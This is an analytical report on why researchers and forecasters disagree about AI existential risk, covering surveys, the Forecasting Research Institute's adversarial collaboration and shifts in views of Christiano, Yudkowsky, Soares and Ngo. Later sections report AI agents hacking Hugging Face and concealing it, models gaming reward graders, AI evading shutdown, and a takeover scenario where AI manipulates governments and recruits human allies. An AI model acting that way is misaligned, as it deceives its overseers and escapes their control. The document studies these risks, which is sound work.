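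When CaML published the polls, it asked voters to treat their level of agreement as a probability. The middle of the scale would then mean a 50% chance, but many people would use it to mean they had no opinion, and CaML could not tell the difference. One commenter declined to vote because some of their answers could have been anything from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on the definitions. They asked, for example, whether "benchmarks will become useless" meant 90% of benchmarks or 99.9%, and by when. CaML replied that more detailed questions might put people off, which is a real drawback for a poll meant to take five minutes.

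AE Studio's paired questions avoid much of this problem. Respondents who misread a statement probably misread it the same way when predicting their colleagues' answers, so the gap between actual and predicted answers is more reliable than either figure alone.

### Where the alignment field and other researchers part

None of these surveys explains why AI researchers who accept that alignment is an important problem mostly work on something else. Vael Gates came closer to an explanation by interviewing 97 machine-learning researchers in February and March 2022, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates asked what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. At some point in their interviews, 55 of them called the argument valid, and 40 others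 responded but never did.

Sceptics often said that normal AI development would solve the problem, that testing would catch failures before anyone relied on the systems, or that alignment didn't need to be perfect. Alignment researchers such as Shah and Carlsmith use versions of the same arguments as reasons for some hope while they work on the risk, whereas many of Gates's interviewees treated them as reasons to leave the subject to others. Most interviewees who did not want to work on alignment said that it was not their problem, or that they would first need to see examples in existing systems.

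Gates's figures are rough. One person labelled most of the transcripts, nobody checked the labels systematically, and the interviewer skipped some questions when a participant seemed uninterested.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews, then wrote nine questionnaire statements based on them. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Most of the safety researchers who replied came from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field also attended.

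Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected drives for self-preservation to emerge and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The clusters come from correlations between answers, which show that certain beliefs tend to go together but would also appear if people were spread evenly between the two views, so they don't establish that AI researchers form two separate camps.

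The averages for each profession are more revealing. On this scale, 1 means "strongly disagree" and 5 means "strongly agree".

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
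| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers and the other groups gave similar answers about whether AI will develop a drive to preserve itself. They differed far more on whether people could simply turn it off and whether AGI is near enough to worry about. Their main disagreement may therefore be over control and timing, and much less over whether advanced AI would be an agent. The evidence is weak, because every average for the safety researchers is a whole number divided by seven, which suggests that there were only seven of them.

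Debates within alignment start from the premise that an AI might resist being turned off, which many of these academics and engineers have not accepted. Yudkowsky, Christiano and Shah all accept it and argue about whether people will learn to prevent such resistance in time. AE Studio's respondents favored different ways of preventing it. An experiment that showed which interpretability methods a deceptive model could evade might settle part of that argument, but it would matter little to someone who thinks that AGI is a century away or that the off switch will always work. They would be more likely to change their mind if they saw AI improve quickly or a system avoid being shut down.

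Field attributes some of the scepticism to unfamiliarity. Among respondents, 63% had heard no more than the name of instrumental convergence, the idea behind the second half of Russell's argument, and only 21% knew it well or fairly well. For the alignment problem, 33% had heard no more than the name. But respondents could know an idea without knowing the term for it. Half agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts. Unfamiliarity also extended to "empirical risk minimisation", a standard term in machine learning theory, with 43% having heard no more than the name.

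The link between knowledge and concern is also modest. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that others overstate the risks, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Gates similarly found that people who had heard of AI alignment were only a little more likely to accept the argument for it. Some people who know the arguments also disagree with them, as Thorstad does in his criticism of instrumental convergence.

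Field tested the explanation by giving each respondent one of four short readings, including a passage by Russell on alignment and, for comparison, a magazine article on AI misuse that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. They liked Russell's passage best, but their answers shifted only slightly towards concern, and Field could not show that any reading had an effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each reading, so the test could easily have missed a modest change. Gates had used interviews, which are closer to a real conversation. About half of the interviewees who replied to a follow-up five or six months later said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

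## A structured study of whether argument changes estimates of AI risk

Field gave people one short reading and Gates gave them one interview, so neither could measure the effect of weeks of argument. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, paid 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to discuss it for eight weeks. FRI wanted to know why a larger attempt at persuasion had failed the year before.

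The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, rewarded superforecasters and specialists for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI specialist gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe and a 3% chance of AI-caused extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, but neither persuaded the other about the risks by the end of the century.

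Some readers thought the tournament had been too shallow to persuade anyone. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that two months of discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little. One participant reported seeing nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. FRI designed the 2023 study partly to test these complaints.

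### Eight weeks of discussion

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose 11 sceptics who had each put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons for their forecasts. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, whom the organisers expected to put that chance above 10%. The organisers began their search for these participants with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

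The sceptics first read Karnofsky's essays on why this century may be the most important in history, along with other material on AI risk. Both groups then argued on a private forum, where moderators stepped in if a discussion became combative. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, usually with a moderator. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

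Every participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below 1 million for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
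| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but argument does not explain much of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three lowered them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. Another had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans arrived. One had come to think that AI might take over without causing a catastrophe as the study defined it, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

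People in other adversarial collaborations seem to have changed their views more, although the evidence is rough. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* sorts scholars' accounts of whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars usually had new experimental results to respond to. FRI's participants were discussing what might happen by 2100, which no experiment can test, so they had each other's reasoning and the news to go on.

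### How to score a crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. The organisers turned 33 of these into questions. People spent about ten minutes on each question, and about an hour on each of four of the most promising.

Each participant gave their current estimate of the risk, the chance that the event would happen, and what their estimate would become if it did. The organisers then calculated what it would become if the event did not happen, since the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the current one. Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, in which case her estimate would rise to 28%. Her estimate must then fall to about 15.7% if AI does not gain these abilities by that date.

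The "value of information" of a question is how much its answer would change one person's estimate, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. A question has no value to someone whose estimate would be the same either way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's published data, *adversarial-collab*, a sceptic with the alias Eve gave a 3% risk of catastrophe whether or not AI-assisted cyberattacks became a serious problem. A question about an alarming event also has a low value if the person thinks the event will almost certainly not happen. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed people in two incidents, the second much worse than the first, but the median sceptic gave this only about a 0.2% chance.

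The organisers measured changes in estimates on a logarithmic scale, on which a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than one from 15% to 18%. They also compared each question with an imaginary oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. The most useful question was 5.3% as useful as the oracle for the median concerned participant, and 9.5% as useful for the median sceptic. For example, a question about an event with a 20% chance of happening would be about 5.3% as useful as the oracle to a concerned participant whose estimate is 25%, if that estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't.

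The "value of discrimination" measures how much closer two people can expect their views to be once they know the answer to a question, and it is negative if they can expect to be further apart. The table shows the median forecasts for some of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row need not be consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Risk if it happens / if not, concerned | Chance, sceptical | Risk if it happens / if not, sceptical |
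|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Experts agree on an in-principle solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
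| The median superforecaster gives at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI intentionally sways a democratic election by itself | 2% | 20% / 20.9% | 0.3% | 1% / 0.1% |

The most useful questions for the concerned participants were mostly about alignment research, while those for the sceptics were about deadly technologies and AI seeking power. An agreed solution to alignment would almost eliminate the concerned group's worry but would not change the median sceptic's estimate.

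Six questions had no value for the median member of either group. They included whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year, whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release, and whether researchers would publish at least four demonstrations of instrumental convergence. Both groups thought instrumental convergence mattered, but some participants expected such demonstrations to be easy to produce or hard to judge, so the problem seems to have been the question's wording.

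### The strongest crux, worked through

The question in the table's first row would bring the groups closest together. The answer is yes if METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project concludes by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation when operating "in the wild". METR tests whether leading AI systems could cause catastrophes.

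The organisers scored the question for all 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The middle pair was Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was concerned (both names are aliases).

| | Risk now | Chance of the finding | Risk if METR finds it | Risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake | 0.20% | 15.0% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap | 22.7 points | | about 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

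To weight the two outcomes, the organisers converted Yael's and Blake's probabilities for the finding to odds, took the geometric mean (the square root of the product) and converted it back to a probability. Yael's odds are 0.315 ÷ 0.685, or 0.460, and Blake's are 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or 0.176. Their geometric mean is 0.285, a probability of about 22.2%. A simple weighted average then gives an expected gap of 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, on which the pair's expected disagreement falls by 5.35%.

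The best question in the study would therefore narrow a gap of nearly 23 points by about one. Almost all of that reduction would come from Yael worrying less if METR finds nothing. If METR does find these abilities, Yael's estimate will rise by 7.6 points and Blake's by 0.02, so the two will be further apart than they were in 2023.

By their own forecasts, neither Yael nor Blake expects to move on average. Yael's two possible estimates, weighted by the 31.5% chance Yael gives the finding, average 22.9% again. The expected gap shrinks because Blake thinks the finding is less likely, which brings the combined probability below Yael's and gives more weight to the outcome that would reassure Yael. If they had agreed about how likely it was, their expected gap in percentage points would have stayed the same. A near-term crux can therefore greatly narrow a disagreement only between people who already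 disagree about the near term. In another pair, Riley gave the finding a 55% chance and Flint gave it 1%, and the question would remove about 23% of their disagreement.

The question was the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting both the ten-minute and one-hour versions. The answer would make no difference to many of the other pairs and would move a few further apart. Some concerned participants thought the finding would be a good sign, because it would mean evaluators were doing their job in time for governments to respond.

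The question that would separate the groups most was whether three of Christiano, Soares, Ngo, Shah and Neel Nanda would halve their estimates of AI risk by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate too. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their estimates at all, and one said these researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

### Four explanations for the gap

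The study found evidence against the most obvious explanation for the disagreement, that the two sides had not engaged with each other's arguments or had not understood them. In a survey at the end, each side listed its own best arguments and the other side's, and the lists mostly matched. But the organisers judged the match themselves. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* also noticed that the sceptics' list of the concerned group's arguments left out the point that survival also needs many things to go right. Some participants thought the other group misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion, and "moderate" seems closer. It is good enough to reject the idea that the sceptics had never heard the case for concern.

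Different expectations about the years to 2030 explained little of the disagreement either. No single question accounted for more than about 5–10% of it between typical pairs. The organisers did not ask what people would think if several surprising events happened together, so near-term events could matter more than these scores suggest. The sceptics' low starting point also limited how far they could expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%, because a 10% chance of holding a 1% estimate already contributes 0.1% to their current one.

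Expectations about the longer term explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics expected a "long tail" of important tasks that still needed people, or thought that AI would be slow to master physical work. The median sceptic also gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be in wide use, against 4% for the median concerned participant.

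The groups' estimates were much closer for a broader set of bad outcomes caused by AI over a thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average wellbeing below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median. Rosenberg and colleagues treat the last row as substantial evidence that the disagreement is partly about timing. Timing probably is part of it, but nobody has shown any skill at forecasting a thousand years ahead, and groups with similar totals can fear different outcomes. The sceptics gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would greatly reduce human wellbeing by 2100, compared with 2% for the concerned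 group. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by then, compared with 0.02% for the sceptics.

The organisers asked how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. Participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as evidence that AI was becoming dangerously powerful, and others as evidence that people had learned to control it.

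The last explanation was a difference of worldview that goes beyond AI. As a participant with the alias Teshi described it, sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned participants do the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive. Either method produces a small number, which is much the same problem Soares had raised about Carlsmith's premises. The sceptics also gave more weight to the rule that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group thought no past case was similar enough to AI to be a good guide, except perhaps what happened to other large animals when humans arrived.

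This explanation is the least tested of the four, because the organisers inferred it from what people wrote during the project. One commenter pointed out that a taste for multi-step arguments counts as a general worldview only if the concerned group also trusts such arguments on other subjects. Another suggested that anyone predicting something unprecedented has to argue from theory, so the pattern may reflect which side each person was defending. Asking both groups about another disputed long-term risk would help separate these possibilities. There is one hint in the 2022 tournament, where people who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks.

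### How much the numbers can bear

With 11 people in each group, one person's change of mind can shift a median, and Rosenberg and colleagues warn that many of the cruxes are not reliably better than others. The organisers also chose people because they disagreed, so a confident sceptic who doesn't move is weaker evidence against the arguments for AI risk than an ordinary superforecaster who doesn't move would be. One of the two specialists among the sceptics replied that the result is still informative, because deeper study could have exposed gaps in the sceptics' early thinking and raised their estimates by a few points.

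The forecasts about hypothetical events were unstable. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant gave a 37% risk of catastrophe if AI killed people in two escalating incidents. After about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17%, so the same kind of event had gone from raising their estimate of the risk to lowering it. Concerned participants also said that new AI policies would barely change their estimates, but several lowered them during the study because policymakers were paying attention. If people predict their own reactions this badly, the crux scores are rough guides at best.

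The definition of catastrophe probably widened the gap a little. A commenter called Ryan thought that only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from an AI takeover would meet it, because the economy would keep growing and the AI would probably keep some people alive. The organisers replied that they had tried a broader definition but could not find workable criteria. When they also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, so most of the gap remained.

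The study also looked at disagreement between people worried about AI and generalists who mostly were not. It can't show what would lead Yudkowsky and Christiano to agree, or whether a dispute between two alignment researchers would last as long. Alignment researchers share more premises and care about the same evidence, which might make agreement easier. But estimates within the concerned group ranged from 2.4% to 55% at the end, and the organisers did not pair its members with one another.

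### What has happened since

The study later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Most of its questions have a deadline in 2030. They can resolve yes before then, but they can't resolve no until the deadline passes, and the convergence expected from the strongest crux depends mainly on METR finding nothing.

In 2023 the median concerned participant gave AI a 10% chance of solving novel mathematics problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave 20%. AI has since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so the answer is probably already yes, unless the question's exact terms were unusually strict. Participants did not expect the answer to change their risk estimates much. The sceptics' median estimate was 0.12% if AI solved such problems and 0.10% if it didn't, and the concerned group's was 20% if it did and 23.75% if it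 didn't.

FRI has also checked the tournament's forecasts on 38 questions that came due by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both underestimated AI progress. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters gave only a 9.7% probability to the benchmark results that AI achieved. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and specialists expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025.

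These errors count most against sceptics who relied on slow progress. One of them had said that he would see the risk very differently if the question were about the 22nd century, so evidence that AI is arriving early should worry him. The errors count less against sceptics who expected powerful AI this century, as the median sceptic in the 2023 study did, but doubted that it would want to kill everyone or be able to. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, so their accuracy gives no reason to prefer either group's estimates for 2100.

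## Who has changed their mind since 2021

The forecasters who argued for eight weeks in 2023 finished almost as far apart as they started. In the five years since the discussions in MIRI's chat logs, some of the researchers who took part have begun to sound alike. They may still disagree about a lot, because people can converge on any of four separate questions: how likely a catastrophe is, when powerful AI will arrive, why alignment is hard, and what anyone should do about it. Someone who now expects powerful AI twenty years sooner than they used to will sound more pessimistic, even if they explain the problem exactly as they did before.

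### What they reported at the time

On 14 September 2021, Ngo asked Yudkowsky how far Christiano's arguments had changed his mind about recursive self-improvement. Christiano had argued that AI would make substantial progress before it began to improve itself in a runaway loop. Yudkowsky said he did not remember "being shifted by Paul on this at all". He said AlphaZero and the rise of deep learning had shifted his views a lot, and asked what Christiano's arguments added to that.

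Yudkowsky did think he had made a mistake that he could have foreseen. He explained it with his Law of Earlier Failure, which says that people imagine failing at the interesting part of a problem but usually fail sooner, at a dull part. A start-up might worry about serving a million users and then collapse because it can't hire enough programmers. In 2008 Yudkowsky had relied on self-improvement to answer Hanson, but Hanson's view failed earlier and for a duller reason, when developers got results by running their methods on thousands of chips. Yudkowsky traced his mistake to the audience, which had been nodding along to Hanson. He had focused on how Hanson might be right and how to persuade the listeners, and had not asked whether AI might move faster than he himself expected. He added that if he was wrong about other things, he could plausibly be wrong in a similar way.

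Yudkowsky was unusually frank about this forecasting error, but correcting it gave him no reason for hope, because it meant powerful AI could arrive by a simpler route than he had imagined.

Ngo also changed his mind that day, but only about how much the two disagreed. Yudkowsky had said that people should stay open to a "miracle", and Ngo asked how likely one was to save us. Yudkowsky was reluctant to give a number but said less than 10%, largely because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of a miracle. Ngo then said he was "significantly less confident about how much we actually disagree", at least about how AI thinks. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo seemed to expect a particular miracle, in which the theory of consequentialism turned out not to apply, and that his own model, unlike Ngo's, ruled this out.

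In most of the other changes of mind in the transcripts, the speaker revised a single premise without giving a new estimate of the danger. For example, Yudkowsky conceded points about the chip supply chain and the Atari result, and Christiano conceded points about the transformer and his first Olympiad forecast.

By the closing thread, Ngo had lost confidence in the debate format. He did not find Yudkowsky's core intuitions about intelligence too implausible, but he didn't think they were compelling enough to support such strong conclusions. He proposed that critics stop debating Yudkowsky and try to derive his conclusions from inside his worldview, in the hope of finding clearer cruxes. One reader of the later dialogues reported being less sure than before of what "corrigibility" meant, which was reasonable because Shah and Yudkowsky had used the word differently.

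### Where they stood by 2025 and 2026

The table compares each main participant's position in the early debates with the latest position traced. "Not traced" means that this report found no later position, though the person may have stated one or changed their mind.

| Participant | View in 2021–22 | Latest view traced | Stated cause of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040; a good chance that AI disempowers humanity | About a 10% risk of AI takeover within a year; roughly even odds within three if development continues at full speed (November 2026) | The past three to six months of AI progress; the automation of AI research |
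| Yudkowsky | The situation is "incredibly grim"; an early AGI project must stop all the others | Extinction is the expected outcome of building superintelligence with present methods; governments should stop it (2025) | Not traced |
| Soares | More than a 77% chance of catastrophe by 2070 | More than a 50% chance that humanity has less than a decade left (October 2026) | Not traced |
| Ngo | AI might speed up alignment research; evidence of danger might make leaders slow down | Alignment researchers helped to speed up AI, and current strategies may repeat the mistake (2026) | The field's record over the past decade |
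| Shah | Ordinary techniques have a substantial chance of becoming good enough | No compelling argument that AI gets catastrophic goals by default, but the possibility justifies a great deal of work (2026) | No change traced |
| Cotra | AI is at a stage like the early years of commercial aircraft | A median of 13 years until AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs (2023); nothing later traced | Not traced |
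| Shulman | Many small advances average into steady progress | Not traced | Not traced |

Soares's two figures suggest that he expects the end sooner, but they can't show that he thinks survival is less likely than he did before, because one covered 49 years and the other covers ten. In *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026), he compares his confidence to that of someone facing the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, sure of losing but not of which piece will deliver checkmate. This helps explain why objections to particular stories of how AI would win have had little effect on him.

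MIRI's timelines were already short in 2025. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky and Soares, wrote in *The Problem* that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

The clearest change in MIRI's position is that it now argues a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. In a podcast reported by Gioino, Soares said he could imagine favouring air strikes on data centres in Canada if someone there had a real chance of building a superintelligence. Asked what he would do with an unlimited budget, he said he would buy the chip supply chain and stop supplying chips. Yudkowsky's stock example of a pivotal act had been melting the world's GPUs. The aim of denying everyone the chips has hardly changed, but MIRI now looks to governments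 to achieve it instead of to an AI.

Soares may also have become a little more hopeful about warnings. In 2021 he expected society to waste any it got. In July 2026 a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and many of them tried to hide what they had done. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) lists the hack among the events since the book came out, along with agents getting onto the internet from inside OpenAI that spring. Soares said the hack gave him hope because it showed parts of his argument to the public without, as far as anyone knew, doing lasting harm. That September, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon was about to resign, Soares suggested that he organise his colleagues instead. Coxon quit anyway, with a public warning that spread widely, and Soares said he was "super glad that he ignored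 my advice".

### Ngo's reversal

Ngo has changed his mind about the field's strategy more openly than anyone else in the 2021 logs. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (August 2026), he describes how alignment researchers helped advance the most capable AI over the past decade. He argues that this has erased most of the distinction between "alignment research" and "capabilities research", and that the three leading companies pushed towards AGI in the name of safety.

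*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply by another writer, quotes Ngo's verdict on his own part in this. He had been among those who pressed alignment researchers to engage with the outlook of mainstream machine learning, and he now counts that as "a significant mistake". By this he means that they took on the other field's basic concepts at the expense of their own, which concern agents and goals. Ngo lists four current strategies that he thinks may repeat past errors:

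- trying to convince the American government to take AGI much more seriously
- alignment research that closely resembles work on making AI more capable, above all building automated alignment researchers
- trusting Anthropic too much, as people had once trusted OpenAI
- giving up clear thinking about politics in order to conform

Two of these are hard to reconcile with Ngo's hopes in 2021 that AI would help with alignment research and that evidence would move political leaders. Yudkowsky rejected both hopes at the time. MIRI has since begun appealing to governments while Ngo has grown wary of doing so, which nearly reverses their earlier positions.

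Ngo has moved some way towards the outlook he proposed to take up in the closing thread, but he doesn't share Yudkowsky's confidence. He still makes his 2021 complaint that the rationalist community around LessWrong treated informal, abstract arguments about AI risk as far more decisive than they were. He also remains more hopeful about cooperation than Yudkowsky was in 2021, and criticises the AI 2040 scenario for presenting a race between the United States and China as the default and trust between them as naive.

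The reply's author disputes part of this history, arguing that machine-learning researchers had little reason to adopt the alignment field's concepts before experiments supported them. The striking results, such as models that gamed their rewards, mostly came after 2024, so on this view more confidence in its own ideas would not have won the field many converts earlier. The author also thinks that alerting the American government is one of the few ways to restrain less careful companies such as xAI. Ngo's case depends on the field having had a better option at the time, so both points need an answer.

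### Whether Christiano came round to Yudkowsky

Christiano gave the 2026 Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, on three nights in November. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) reports that he opened by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development went on as fast as possible. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military. He told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely way for most of them to die.

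This sounds like the view he opposed throughout 2021. To find out whether it is the same view, we need to consider the four kinds of agreement separately.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have changed most. In 2022, Christiano put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 25% and said that an AI winning an Olympiad gold medal would raise it to perhaps 40%. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), an interview published the week after the lectures, he gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He attributed the change to recent events, above all that AI was increasingly automating its own development. He told the Toronto audience that the previous three to six months had been extremely alarming to people who follow the field closely.

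His numbers could also imply a hard takeoff. If superintelligence arrived by late 2027 and the economy then doubled within a year, no four-year doubling would have come first, so the takeoff would count as hard by his own test. This is an inference from his forecast, and it fails if even a superintelligence would take years to transform the economy. Still, it brings him closer to Yudkowsky on the question they had argued about longest.

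**Probability** is harder to compare. Christiano told Patel that the risk of takeover within a year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. If a takeover requires superintelligence, dividing 10% by the one-third chance of building one that soon implies that he gives it well over a 30% chance of taking over within the year. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with today's methods would almost certainly end human life. Christiano's figures don't rule out a takeover being that likely, but he describes a milder outcome. By takeover he means the end of human self-government, even if people survive, though he thinks it reasonably likely that many would die.

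A higher estimate in 2026 need not mean the earlier one was wrong. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance can consistently expect a 20% chance of later raising that estimate to 50%, if they would otherwise lower it to zero. Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, reported that Christiano thought there was not yet good evidence for confident pessimism, and that people who were unworried then might well become worried as human-level AI approached. He was describing other people, but his own alarm has followed the same pattern. Yudkowsky has little patience with this. He complained to Ngo in 2021 that people insist on learning things the hard way and then act surprised, when they could foresee what would change their minds and change them at once.

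Christiano and Yudkowsky still differ on **why alignment is hard**, and this is where Christiano's account has changed least. The journalist Shivaune Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that he worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. He had described much the same failure in MIRI's closing thread, where he said that an alignment method typically works while a system can't overpower or outsmart its overseers, and breaks down once it can. Yudkowsky thinks that accepting correction conflicts with what makes a system good at planning, and that better grading would therefore not help.

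In the interview Christiano expected that fixing reward hacks and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models. He gave no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and hoped that AI systems would find the answer during the intelligence explosion. In 2021 Yudkowsky had said that using AI to solve alignment was more dangerous than using it to build nanotechnology. So five years later they still disagree about whether AI can do alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use.

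In 2019 Christiano named a crux with two conditions, that the problem could not be solved with existing techniques and that better evidence of this would never appear. His statements of November 2026 meet neither condition. He calls present approaches inadequate for superintelligence, which is a weaker claim than saying the problem can't be solved with existing techniques, and he hopes governments will respond to the evidence by putting the brakes on AI development.

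Christiano's picture of how a takeover would happen has changed more. On AXRP in December 2021, his baseline was that people would gradually hand decisions over to AI until they could no longer take them back. His 2026 version is faster and more hostile. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he told his Toronto audience an AI could recruit human allies and play governments, companies and the public off against one another. If a government tried to shut the system down, the public might not know whether the AI or the government was at fault. This is closer to Yudkowsky's idea of a sudden defeat, though it depends on politics rather than the microscopic factories Yudkowsky described, and Christiano had already allowed in 2022 for an abrupt coup.

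The two men seem to agree most on **what to do**, since both now want AI companies to stop something. Christiano said of the laboratories' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. But he wants the pause to last only until companies can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence halfway through the intelligence explosion, and the companies could not risk slowing down even if they saw their own systems going wrong. By this argument, the work could resume once security was good enough. Yudkowsky and Soares would still object, because they think even the most secure company would not know how to align what it was building.

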